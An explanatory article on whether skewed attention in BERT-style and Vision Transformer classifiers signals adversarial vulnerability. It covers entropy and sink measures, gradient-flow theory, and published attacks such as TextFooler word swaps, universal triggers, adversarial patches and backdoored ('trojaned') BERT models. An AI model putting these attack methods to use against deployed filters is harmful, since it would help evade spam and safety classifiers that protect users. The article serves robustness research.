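# Skewed Attention in Transformer Classifiers as a Sign of Adversarial Vulnerability

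## Transformer classifiers, attention and adversarial inputs

A transformer classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as an email or a photograph, one label from a fixed list. It splits the input into small units called tokens and repeatedly mixes information between them. Attention weights set how much each token contributes to this mixing. They are often very uneven, and a single word, punctuation mark or image patch can receive most of the total. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would still give it the original label. Uneven attention could be a sign of vulnerability to such inputs, because an attacker might need to alter only the token that receives most of the attention.

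Small classifiers of this kind remain useful even though large language models can do the same jobs. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, Roitman (2026) gives their response time as 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model, which can also cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. Roitman's examples include flagging spam and checking whether a generated answer is safe to display, two jobs where someone may have a reason to fool the model.

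### From input to label

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used it to build a general-purpose text model that a user can turn into a classifier by adding one output layer and training on labelled examples. BERT splits a text into words and pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, puts a classification token, CLS, in front, and marks off sentences with a separator token. It represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model, and adds another vector for the token's position, because attention alone does not register word order.

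A transformer needs only a different first step to process images. The Vision Transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² tokens. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens, and a classification token added at the front brings the total to 197.

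The mixing happens in attention heads. For each token, a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's vector with matrices that the model learned in training. The product of one token's query with another token's key is an attention score, a number that is high when the two match. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that every weight is positive and the weights add up to 1. The first token receives the average of all the value vectors, each counted according to its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

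softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key vector, 64 in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because the product of two random vectors has a variance that grows with d. They suspected that very large scores would push the softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes. Even with the scaling, the exponential stretches differences. A lead of 1 in the scaled score multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a lead of 3 multiplies it by about 20.

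A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and then passes every token's vector separately through a small feed-forward network. Residual connections add the output of each of these two steps to the vector that went in, so the old content survives unless a later step cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running sum as a channel that all heads read from and write to. It also separates two functions of a head. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it carries over. A token can therefore have an attention weight of 0.8 and contribute almost nothing if what the head carries over from it is close to zero.

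BERT classifies a text by multiplying the final-layer vector at the CLS position by a matrix with one row per label, then applying a softmax to get probabilities. The feed-forward networks process each token separately, so information from other tokens can reach CLS only through attention. This makes attention a good place to look for weak spots, but there is a lot to examine. BERT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads, which produce 144 attention patterns for every input, and a Vision Transformer of the same size computes about 5.6 million attention weights for a single 197-token image. Describing a classifier's attention as "skewed" therefore requires specifying the heads, layers and query token.

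Some classifiers are built from text-generating models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) made theirs from models in the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families by replacing the output layer with a classification layer. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the entire input.

### Kinds of adversarial input

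Word substitution is the classic attack on text. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), first deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the right label drops. Starting with the most influential word, it then collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards those that have the wrong part of speech or, according to a separate language model, change the sentence's meaning too much. If a remaining candidate flips the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers confidence most and moves to the next word. Against BERT on IMDB film reviews, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 words in a review of average length. Other attacks change fewer words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that most successful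 attacks by BeamAttack, a search method for fooling misinformation detectors, changed a single word, whether the target was BERT, its successor RoBERTa or an older type of network.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers individual word substitutions from four attacks and asked whether each one preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, the mildest of the four, only 24% of the substitutions scored above "somewhat agree" when the workers saw the surrounding words. Since most attacks change several words and one bad substitution is enough to change the text's meaning, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve it.

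That objection is serious, but it sets a stricter test than the definition of an adversarial input, because a swap can change what a sentence means and leave a film review just as favourable. Jin and colleagues had people label altered texts and reported that the texts mostly kept their original label, but the film reviews in that check came from an attack on an older kind of network, not from the attack on BERT. The success rates of word-substitution attacks on BERT are therefore best read as upper limits.

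Insertion attacks add new words to a text without changing the original ones. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) looks for short phrases that work on any input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The text classifiers in that study were not transformers. Howe and colleagues later fooled transformer classifiers with suffixes of 10 or 25 tokens, optimised separately for each input.

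Some edits fail to fool a classifier. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes a spam filter based on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, whose spam probabilities generally stayed high after mild word swaps, spacing changes and the addition of a short harmless phrase. Text is awkward to attack because words are discrete and the edited text still has to make sense.

Images are easier to attack than text because an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and can follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input most increases the model's error. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on a model that is given an image of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. After four steps of optimisation, "stop" still scored higher than "go" in the model's output, at 13.1 to 11.8.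 After twenty steps, "go" scored higher, at 13.7 to 5.6.

An attacker trying to fool a street camera can't edit every pixel, and may instead use a patch, which is a small region, such as a sticker, that doesn't have to be inconspicuous. NVIDIA found that its own simple patches would need pixel-perfect placement to work. Attackers make patches more robust by optimising them over random shifts, rotations and changes in brightness.

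A backdoor trigger works differently because the attacker tampers with the model's training. The attacker adds examples containing some pattern, such as a rare word or a coloured square, to the training data and gives them a chosen label. The trained model then behaves normally until the pattern appears in an input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that backdoor poisoning requires control over both the training data and the later input. The phrases that Wallace and colleagues found through their search are also called triggers, but they exploit weaknesses that arose from ordinary training.

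### Access, and how to count a success

An attacker's methods depend on their access to the system. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. Such an attacker can compute gradients and read the attention weights for any input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the returned labels or, at best, confidence scores. Grey-box attacks fall in between.

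TextFooler is a black-box attack, so it needs many queries, averaging 1,134 per IMDB review against BERT. It finds important words by deleting them, without using attention. A black-box attacker who wanted to target heavily attended tokens would have to guess which ones they were, or compute attention on a substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the target, which attacks quite often do.

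White-box tests are worth running even when no real attacker would have access to the model's internals, because they show the worst case. They include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence or detector they target. NIST points to a long record of defences that withstood standard attacks but failed against stronger ones. Real attackers may be less sophisticated. NIST describes a case in which researchers reviewed images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and picked out 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using optimisation.

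Two metrics measure how much an attack harms a classifier. Robust accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on inputs that an attacker has modified. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack produces the wrong label it aims for, but papers use different denominators. Howe and colleagues divide by the number of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, since the attack might not be the cause of errors on the others. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) counts the same successes but divides by the size of the whole test set.

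TextFooler's result on IMDB shows how the two formulas for attack success rate differ. BERT classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly before the attack and 13.6% after it. The second figure is its robust accuracy. The attack's success rate is 77.3% as a share of the whole test set, and 85% as a share of the reviews that BERT originally classified correctly.

Both figures depend on the attack as well as the model. Howe and colleagues found that success rates climb smoothly as the attacker uses more computation, so a comparison between two classifiers means little unless both faced the same attack with the same amount of computation. A model's size doesn't reliably predict its robustness. Against one white-box attack on IMDB reviews, the smallest Pythia model failed almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one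 with 124 million.

### A four-word example

Suppose a classifier with one head in one layer reads the four-word review "funny, tender, clever, gripping". Each word carries evidence of +1 for "positive". The output is the attention-weighted average of the evidence, and the label is "positive" whenever the output is above zero. If the words have attention scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3, the exponentials are 1, 2.72, 1 and 20.09. Dividing each by their sum, 24.80, gives weights of about 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81. All the evidence is +1, so the output is 1.

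Now an attacker replaces "gripping" with "slow", which also has a score of 3 but has evidence of −1. The output becomes 0.04 + 0.11 + 0.04 − 0.81 = −0.62, and the label flips. A person would probably still call "funny, tender, clever, slow" a good review. A classifier that gave each word a weight of 0.25 would too, since its output would be 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5.

If the word has weight w, the swap changes its contribution from +w to −w, so the output falls from 1 to 1 − 2w. This is below zero only if w is greater than one half. For several swaps at once, the same rule applies to the combined weight of the swapped words.

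Skew makes this classifier very easy to fool by changing "gripping", but rather hard to fool by changing the other words. Suppose the attacker can't change "gripping" but may replace all three of the other words with negative ones of equal score. Their combined weight is 0.19, so the output is +0.62 and the label stays "positive". Under equal weights, the same three swaps would bring the output down to −0.5.

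The example leaves out most of a real transformer. It has one head, where BERT has 144, and other heads may attend to other words and outweigh this one. It also has only one layer. In a deeper model, the vector at a word's position already contains information from neighbouring words when it reaches later heads, so a heavy weight on that position is not only a weight on that word. Perhaps the example's biggest simplification is that it holds the scores fixed, when a new word brings a new key and therefore a new score. If "slow" had a score of 0 instead of 3, its weight would be 0.17, the output would be +0.65, and the attack would fail. If it had a score of 5, it would receive 97% of the attention. An attacker who can find words like that doesn't need the attention on the original review to be skewed.

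### The inference: three premises and a conclusion

The reasoning that leads from skewed attention to vulnerability can be set out as follows:

1. Attention skew is something we can measure.
2. The tokens that receive the most attention carry the prediction.
3. An attacker can change or replace those tokens.
4. So classifiers with skewed attention are easier to fool.

In the four-word example the three premises hold by construction. In a trained model each of them could fail.

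Skewed attention is hard to measure because "skew" has two meanings. It can mean that attention concentrates on a few tokens within one input, which entropy measures, or that the model favours certain tokens across many inputs, regardless of topic. A classifier might show one kind of skew without the other.

People have traditionally interpreted attention maps by assuming that heavily attended tokens drive the prediction, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail. The review adds that later experiments have strongly challenged this assumption. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a lot of attention weight but contribute little content.

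A spammer chooses the words of an email but cannot edit the CLS token that the classifier puts in front of it. If most of the attention weight is on that token, the spammer cannot exploit the skew by replacing what the classifier attends to most.

Finally, the conclusion is a comparison between classifiers. If two classifiers are equally accurate on clean inputs and face the same attack, a higher attack success rate against the one with more skewed attention would support the conclusion. One flipped label in a skewed model does not support it, since a model with evenly spread attention may be just as easy to fool in some other way.

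Skewed attention on clean inputs, attention capture and attention shifts are different kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. Skew on clean inputs exists before any attack. In attention capture, an attacker's token or patch draws attention away from the rest of the input. This depends on how easily the attention weights move, so a model with evenly spread attention on clean inputs may still be vulnerable. An attention shift is the difference between the attention patterns on a clean input and on its altered version. It may help to detect an attack, but almost any edit that changes the label will move some of the weights, so a shift does not show that the clean pattern was a warning sign.

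## How skewed attention is defined and measured

For each input, an attention head produces a square table of weights, A, where A_ij is the weight that token i gives token j. Each row shows how one token divides its attention, so rows show how concentrated attention is within an input. Each column shows how much attention one token receives from all the tokens. Columns can therefore reveal a preference for a kind of token, if the pattern recurs across many inputs. Measuring an attention shift requires comparing two tables.

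### Concentration within one input

The usual measure of concentration is entropy. For query token i it is

H_i = −Σ_j A_ij ln A_ij

in units called nats. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when n tokens have equal shares. In the four-word review, the weights 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81 give 0.13 + 0.24 + 0.13 + 0.17, or about 0.67 nats. The maximum for four words is 1.39. An even split between two words would give 0.69, so this head is about as concentrated as one that uses only two of the four words.

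Maximum entropy grows with text length, so raw entropies from texts of different lengths are hard to compare. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports an average entropy of 3.89 nats for attention from the CLS token in BERT's last layer, measured on passages of up to 128 tokens. A 40-token text can reach at most 3.69. Dividing entropy by its maximum, ln n, gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1, which is 0.80 for BERT's CLS token at 128 tokens and 0.48 for the four-word review.

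The division corrects only for the way maximum entropy changes with text length. Suppose one token has half the weight and the others share the rest equally. The normalised entropy is then 0.90 in a text of four tokens and 0.64 in a text of 128, although the top token's share is the same. It is therefore safer to compare texts of similar length, even after the correction.

For an attacker who can change only one token, the largest weight in the row may be more informative than entropy. In the four-word example, a single swap flipped the label only if the word had more than half of the weight, and entropy doesn't show whether any word does. A row with 0.5 on one token has an entropy of 0.69 nats if a second token has the other half, but 3.0 nats if a hundred tokens share it. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) uses the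 largest weight, averaged over positions, as a "sparsity score" for each head. This measure ignores the second-largest weight, which matters if an attacker can change two tokens. A row with 0.4 on each of two tokens is a fairly easy target for such an attacker.

Neither measure depends on which token has the weight. If the weight of 0.81 moved from "gripping" to CLS, which an attacker can't edit, both numbers would stay the same.

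### Preference for certain tokens

The total attention that token j receives is the sum of its column, Σ_i A_ij. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a common rule that counts a token as a sink if its total exceeds the average total by some large factor, such as 1,000 in one study of large language models. Every row sums to 1, so the average column total is always 1, and no column total can exceed the number of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore can't contain a sink if the factor is 1,000.

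*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a sink score for each head by dividing the column total by the number of query tokens, which gives an average weight between 0 and 1. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares the first token's share with 1/n, the share it would have if attention were split evenly among n tokens. In a text of 160 tokens, a share near 0.5 is about 80 times the even share.

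An even split is harder to use as a baseline for classifiers built from text-generating models, because each token there can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The columns look heavily skewed even when every token divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it, so that no row is skewed. In a 100-token text, the first token would then receive 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100, or about 5.2 in total, while the last would receive 0.01.

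Some researchers prefer a yes-or-no rule for identifying sink heads. Varre and colleagues call a head a sink head if it gives more than 90% of its attention to the first token, so a head that gives 99% to a separator at the end of the text doesn't count. They applied this rule to small two-layer models, at positions where the tokens were random and there was no useful information for the head to attend to. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) lets the sink be any token but requires every query in a chosen set to give it at least 1 − ε of its attention. With ε at 0.1, each query must give the sink at least 90%, so a 90% average isn't enough. The cut-off is a convention, and a head at 89% behaves much like one at 91%.

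Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) count queries instead of adding up weights. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, they find the token with the largest weight in each row and check whether the same token t comes top in more than a fraction α of the n rows:

(1/n) Σ_i 1[argmax_j A_ij = t] > α

The term 1[…] equals 1 if t has the highest attention weight in row i, and 0 otherwise. A head that passes this test in more than β sentences is an "attention focus head". Lyu and colleagues sort these heads by the kind of token they focus on: strongly positive or negative words, separators (CLS, SEP, commas and full stops), or anything else. For IMDB film reviews, they set α at 0.6 for the first two kinds and 0.5 for the third. For SST-2, whose texts average nine words, they lowered it to 0.3 for all three, so a count of focus heads is hard to interpret without the thresholds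 used.

Lyu and colleagues poisoned some of their models with backdoors, then gave these models clean IMDB reviews. By this rule, an average of 47 of the 96 heads focused on separators and only 7 on sentiment words. More heads qualified for separators even though a head had to focus on them in more than 36 sentences to count, compared with more than 5 for sentiment words.

The rule ignores the margin by which a token ranks first, which can be tiny. Three hypothetical heads processing a 100-token text show how much the measures can disagree. In the first head, each token attends to the next one, and the last token attends to the first.

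| What each token does with its attention | Normalised entropy | Largest weight | Highest total received | Rows with the same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all of it to the next token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Gives all of it to one separator | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100% |
| Gives 0.02 to one separator and splits the rest evenly | 0.999 | 0.02 | 2 | 100% |

The first head's attention is as concentrated as possible but does not favour any one token overall. BERT contains milder versions of this head. Clark and colleagues found five heads that gave, on average, more than half of their attention to the next token, and four that did the same with the previous token. The third head spreads its attention almost evenly and still passes the focus test.

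Image models allow one more measure, because patches have positions. Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023) use attention distance in *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*. With d_ij as the distance in pixels between the centres of patches i and j, it is

AD = Σ_ij A_ij d_ij / Σ_ij A_ij

A low value means that patches attend mostly to their neighbours. The measure describes how far attention reaches, but it is a poor guide to how concentrated that attention is. For example, in a row of three patches 16 pixels apart, even attention gives a distance of 14.2 pixels, while a head that puts all its attention on the left-hand patch gives 16. The sum covers only pairs of patches, so it leaves out the classification token, which has no position in the image.

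### Shift between a clean and an altered input

The simplest way to measure a shift is to compare a row before and after the change, token by token, and take half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ Σ_j |A_ij − A′_ij|

The result is 0 if the two rows are identical and 1 if they put their weight on entirely different tokens. The calculation works only if the tokens line up, which they no longer do if an attacker inserts a word or replaces one with a synonym that BERT splits into more pieces.

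Comparing summary numbers avoids that problem but can miss large shifts in attention. If "funny" and "gripping" traded weights in the four-word review, the row's entropy would still be 0.67 nats, although 77% of the attention had moved. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out when averaged. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) averaged entropy over all heads and query tokens in each layer, then compared clean images with copies that had ordinary, non-adversarial blur or noise. The difference was negative in the early layers and positive later, so an average over the whole network could make the change look much smaller than it was. Lemarchant and colleagues avoid this cancellation by taking the absolute difference between each head's attention distance on a suspect image and its average on clean images,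 then adding these differences across heads.

An attack can succeed without shifting attention. When "slow" replaced "gripping" with the same attention score, the label flipped but every weight in the row stayed the same, so all of these measures would have been zero.

### Averaging over heads, and rollout across layers

A model produces many attention tables for each input, so people often average them, which can hide skew in individual heads. Suppose 12 heads read the four-word review. Eleven of them give each word 0.25, and the twelfth gives "gripping" 0.81. The averaged weight on "gripping" is only 0.30, and the normalised entropy of the averaged weights is 0.996. The average shows almost no skew in this layer, even though the prediction might depend mostly on the twelfth head.

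Averaging attention across heads before computing entropy can hide skew completely. If four heads each give all their attention to a different word, the average is even across those four words, although every head is as skewed as it can be. Computing entropy within each head first and then averaging correctly gives 0 here. This helps less with the lone skewed head, where the average normalised entropy is still 0.96, so the values for individual heads need to be reported too.

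Trained models have such uneven layers. In DINOv2-L, a large general-purpose image model, Fesser and colleagues found heads that had sinks on nearly 80% of images alongside heads that never had any. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports the worst layer for a similar reason.

Combining layers is harder than combining heads, because after the first layer a position no longer holds only its own word. In the phrase "not funny", for example, "funny" might give 0.9 of its attention in layer 1 to "not" and 0.1 to itself, while CLS attends only to itself. In layer 2, the last layer, CLS then gives 0.8 to "funny", 0.2 to itself and nothing to "not". CLS still receives some of the content of "not" through "funny", but the last layer's weights alone don't show this.

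Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout for this problem in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They average the heads in each layer to get a matrix W, then replace it with

0.5W + 0.5I

where I, the identity matrix, stands for the residual connection. Multiplying these matrices from the last layer back to the first gives each input token's share in each final position. For "not funny", the link from CLS to "funny" in layer 2 becomes 0.4, and the link from "funny" to "not" in layer 1 becomes 0.45. The share of "not" is 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. "Funny" gets 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22, and CLS keeps the remaining 0.60.

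Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores, while rollout reached 0.71. The gain almost disappeared on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that the blanking scores and gradients both came from the networks themselves, with no independent record of which words mattered. Rollout also gives the same map for every label.

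As Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) stress in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, the rollout formula contains only attention weights. Its biggest omissions are the value and output matrices, the feed-forward networks, and normalisation, the step that rescales each vector between layers. They also point out that multiplying so many matrices can make the rows of the product nearly alike, which happened increasingly with depth in their models. Every final position then seems to draw on the same few inputs. Similar rows are not in themselves evidence of learning, although they look like a learned preference. Biccari and colleagues compared their trained models, which predicted people's age from blood measurements, with randomly initialised ones and did find different profiles. Without such a comparison, a striking rollout map is hard to interpret.

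### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the hardest case for any measure of skew. Clark and colleagues found one in BERT when they ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through it. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator token, SEP. SEP occurs twice in a 128-token passage, so an even split would give it 1/64 of the attention.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to SEP may be a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing, because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when it has nothing relevant to attend to. In one head, for example, the object of a verb attended to the verb, while words that weren't nouns attended mostly to SEP. Clark and colleagues tested the idea by computing how much a small change in each attention weight would alter BERT's error in predicting missing words. From layer 5 onwards, changes in the attention to SEP made very little difference.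 They also doubted that SEP collected information about a passage for other heads to read, because SEP gave more than 90% of its own attention to SEP tokens and so collected little from the passage.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed how a heavy weight can have so little effect. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* treats a head's output as a sum of terms αf(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the value and output matrices have transformed it, and measures the length of each term, ‖αf(x)‖, instead of α alone. By this measure, SEP, CLS and punctuation contributed little to the output of BERT's heads despite their large weights. SEP's transformed vector tended to be shorter where its weight was larger (rank correlation −0.69), while ordinary tokens showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). Common words also had shorter transformed vectors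 than rare ones, a difference that didn't appear in the attention weights.

Both studies used pretrained BERT without fine-tuning it for classification. They show that attention weight and contribution can differ, but the size of the difference would have to be measured for a particular spam filter.

Suppose a separator replaces "gripping" in the four-word example, with the same weight of 0.81 but a value of 0. It contributes nothing, so the output is 0.04 + 0.11 + 0.04 = +0.19. The entropy is still 0.67 nats and the largest weight is still 0.81, but the label now depends entirely on the other three words, which share 19% of the attention. If an attacker replaces "tender" with a negative word of equal score, the output falls to 0.04 − 0.11 + 0.04 = −0.03 and the label flips. No measure based on the largest weight would have picked out "tender", which has a weight of 0.11.

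Norm-weighted attention would have detected it, but this measure ignores the direction of each contribution. "Slow" and "gripping" have values of −1 and +1, so their contributions have equal length but opposite effects. In a real model, two long vectors may cancel each other, or a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the label.

Since then, researchers have found sinks in most kinds of transformer. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives heavy attention despite having little content. Sinks are mainly SEP and CLS in BERT, often patches of plain background in image models, and usually the first token in large language models. They tend to occur with massive activations, which are a few numbers in a token's vector that are far larger than the rest. According to the survey, unusually large weights in certain feed-forward layers produce these activations, and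 residual connections carry them to later layers. The activations align the token's key with the queries of other tokens, which raises its attention scores. Softmax then gives the token most of the attention weight, while its value vector stays small.

Some of the evidence for this account comes from interventions. When researchers trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model, with an extra learned key and value that every token could attend to, both the massive activations and the sinks disappeared. Su and colleagues still consider the causal evidence incomplete and say how these patterns develop during training is largely unexplored.

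Defining sinks as uninformative can also mislead. In DINOv2-G, a larger relative of DINOv2-L, Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink that look alike in an attention map. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, which fits the no-op explanation. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Setting the value vectors to zero changed the model's final patch vectors very little for the first kind but substantially for the second.

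Fesser and colleagues found that giving a no-op sink an ordinary value vector disrupted the final patch vectors much more than setting its value to zero. The sink's heavy attention weight therefore had little effect only while its value stayed small. They made these changes inside the network, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could do the same by altering pixels, but a near-zero value on clean images doesn't guarantee a near-zero value under attack.

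### A checklist for measuring skew

A claim that one classifier's attention is more skewed than another's should answer these questions:

- Which layer? Give a figure for each layer, or at least the worst layer next to the average.
- Which heads? Compute the measure inside each head before averaging, and report the most skewed heads separately.
- Which query token? If a classifier reads its label from the final CLS vector, only the CLS row affects the label in the last layer. In a classifier built from a text-generating model, the row that counts there is the last token's.
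- Which tokens receive the attention, and how long are their value vectors? Repeat the measurement without CLS, SEP and other tokens that an attacker can't edit, rescaling the remaining weights so that they sum to 1.
- What correction for length? Divide entropy by ln n, compare average weights with an even split over the tokens that each query can attend to, and match the lengths of the texts where possible.
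- Compared with which model? The best comparison is a classifier with the same design, training data and clean accuracy but a different attention pattern. An untrained copy shows how much of the pattern the design produces by itself.

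## Why training concentrates attention, and when one token can then flip the label

Some words attract attention because they predict the label in the training data. Varre and colleagues describe another cause, which is that gradient descent on a softmax tends to push attention towards a single token. This can happen even when every word is equally informative. In a very small classifier, they could then flip the label by swapping one word. The effect faded as they added heads and layers.

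### How a small lead grows

The theory concerns a stripped-down form of attention, the value-softmax model. It has p tokens, each with a value vector v_i and an attention score a_i. Softmax turns the scores into weights s_i, and the output is the weighted average

β = Σ_i s_i v_i

There are no queries or keys. Training adjusts the scores and the values directly, so that β points in the same direction as a target vector β*, which stands for the correct label. It does this by reducing the logistic loss

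ln(1 + exp(−⟨β*, β⟩))

where ⟨β*, β⟩ is the product of the two vectors, a number that grows as β extends further in the target's direction. The loss gets ever closer to zero as this number grows, but never reaches it.

Let u_i be the product of β* with token i's value. It measures how useful the token is for the correct label. Let ū be the average usefulness of all the tokens, weighted by attention. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, scores and usefulness change at these rates:

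da_i/dt = γ s_i (u_i − ū)

du_i/dt = γ ‖β*‖² s_i

The factor γ = 1/(1 + exp(ū)) shrinks as the output improves. The paper's summary equations have a minus sign in front of both rates, but its derivation gives plus signs, which the theorem requires.

According to the first equation, a token's score rises only if the token is more useful than the weighted average. According to the second, a token's usefulness grows faster the more attention it has. The two effects reinforce each other. Suppose three tokens start with equal weights and a usefulness of 1, 0.5 and 0, and β* has length 1. The average usefulness is 0.5 and γ is about 0.38. In one step of size 1, the first token's score rises from 0 to 0.063, the second stays at 0 and the third falls to −0.063. A second step continues the pattern:

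| Token | Weight at start | After one step | After two steps | Usefulness at start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.333 | 0.355 | 0.375 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Second | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Third | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.295 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

In the first step, all three tokens become more useful by the same amount because they still have equal weights. In the second step, the first token improves most. The second token, which began exactly at the average, is now slightly below it (0.63 against 0.65) and starts to lose weight, although its value is still improving.

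Varre and colleagues prove that under logistic loss this process converges to a state in which one token has all the attention. Their theorem assumes that the weights start equal and that no two tokens start with the same usefulness. The token that starts ahead then stays ahead, the gaps in usefulness widen, and the loss goes to zero. If δ is the smallest initial gap, any other token's weight, as a fraction of the leader's, is at most

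1 / (1 + (δ/p) ∫γ dt)

The integral adds up γ over the whole of training. It grows indefinitely, roughly as the logarithm of training time t, so the bound falls slowly to zero. Even a sharper bound in the appendix shrinks only as 1/(ln t)², so increasing t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts it to about a quarter. After an ordinary length of training, a classifier could have very uneven weights and still be some way from the limit.

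The theorem doesn't require the token that receives the most attention to carry better information than the others. In a randomly initialised network, its early lead could be due to chance. Concentration also isn't necessary for a good fit, since equal attention weights with suitable values can produce the same output.

The model's biggest simplification is that it has no input. A real classifier computes its scores from queries and keys that must work for thousands of texts, and training on different texts may push the scores in different directions. The proof also assumes that the loss always pushes the output along β*. Varre and colleagues acknowledge that this may not happen in practice, but attention still concentrated in their experiments without exact alignment.

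An earlier result handles many inputs at once but keeps the values fixed. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* that, from suitable starting points, gradient descent moves the attention parameters toward a direction that separates one token in each input from the rest. The parameters then keep growing in that direction, which widens the differences between scores. In the four-word review, doubling every score would raise the weight of "gripping" from 0.81 to 0.98. The selected token need not be the best in the input, only better than its closest competitors. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) proves a similar separation of the best tokens from the rest. With fixed values, training can only select a token that is already useful, but when the values can change too, as in the model of Varre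 and colleagues, selecting a token also makes it more useful.

### Where the concentration is weaker or absent

The theorem depends on the loss. In regression, where the output has to match a target exactly, the error shrinks exponentially fast, and so does the pressure on the attention scores. The total pressure over training is finite, so the attention weights become uneven but generally don't collapse onto one token. Regression problems that take longer to solve produce more concentration because the pressure lasts longer. The theory predicts the strongest effect in classifiers because they usually train on a loss that, like the logistic loss, keeps rewarding greater confidence after the label is already right.

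This concentration also depends on softmax making the tokens compete. Sigmoid attention gives each token a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−a_i)), computed from its own score alone. These weights have no fixed total, so one token can gain weight without taking any from the others, and the comparison with the average usefulness disappears from the equation. Varre and colleagues did not see the same concentration with sigmoid, or with ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. Softmax's exponential isn't essential, since squaring the scores and dividing each by the sum of the squares can also drive attention onto one token. Dividing the raw scores by their sum usually isn't enough.

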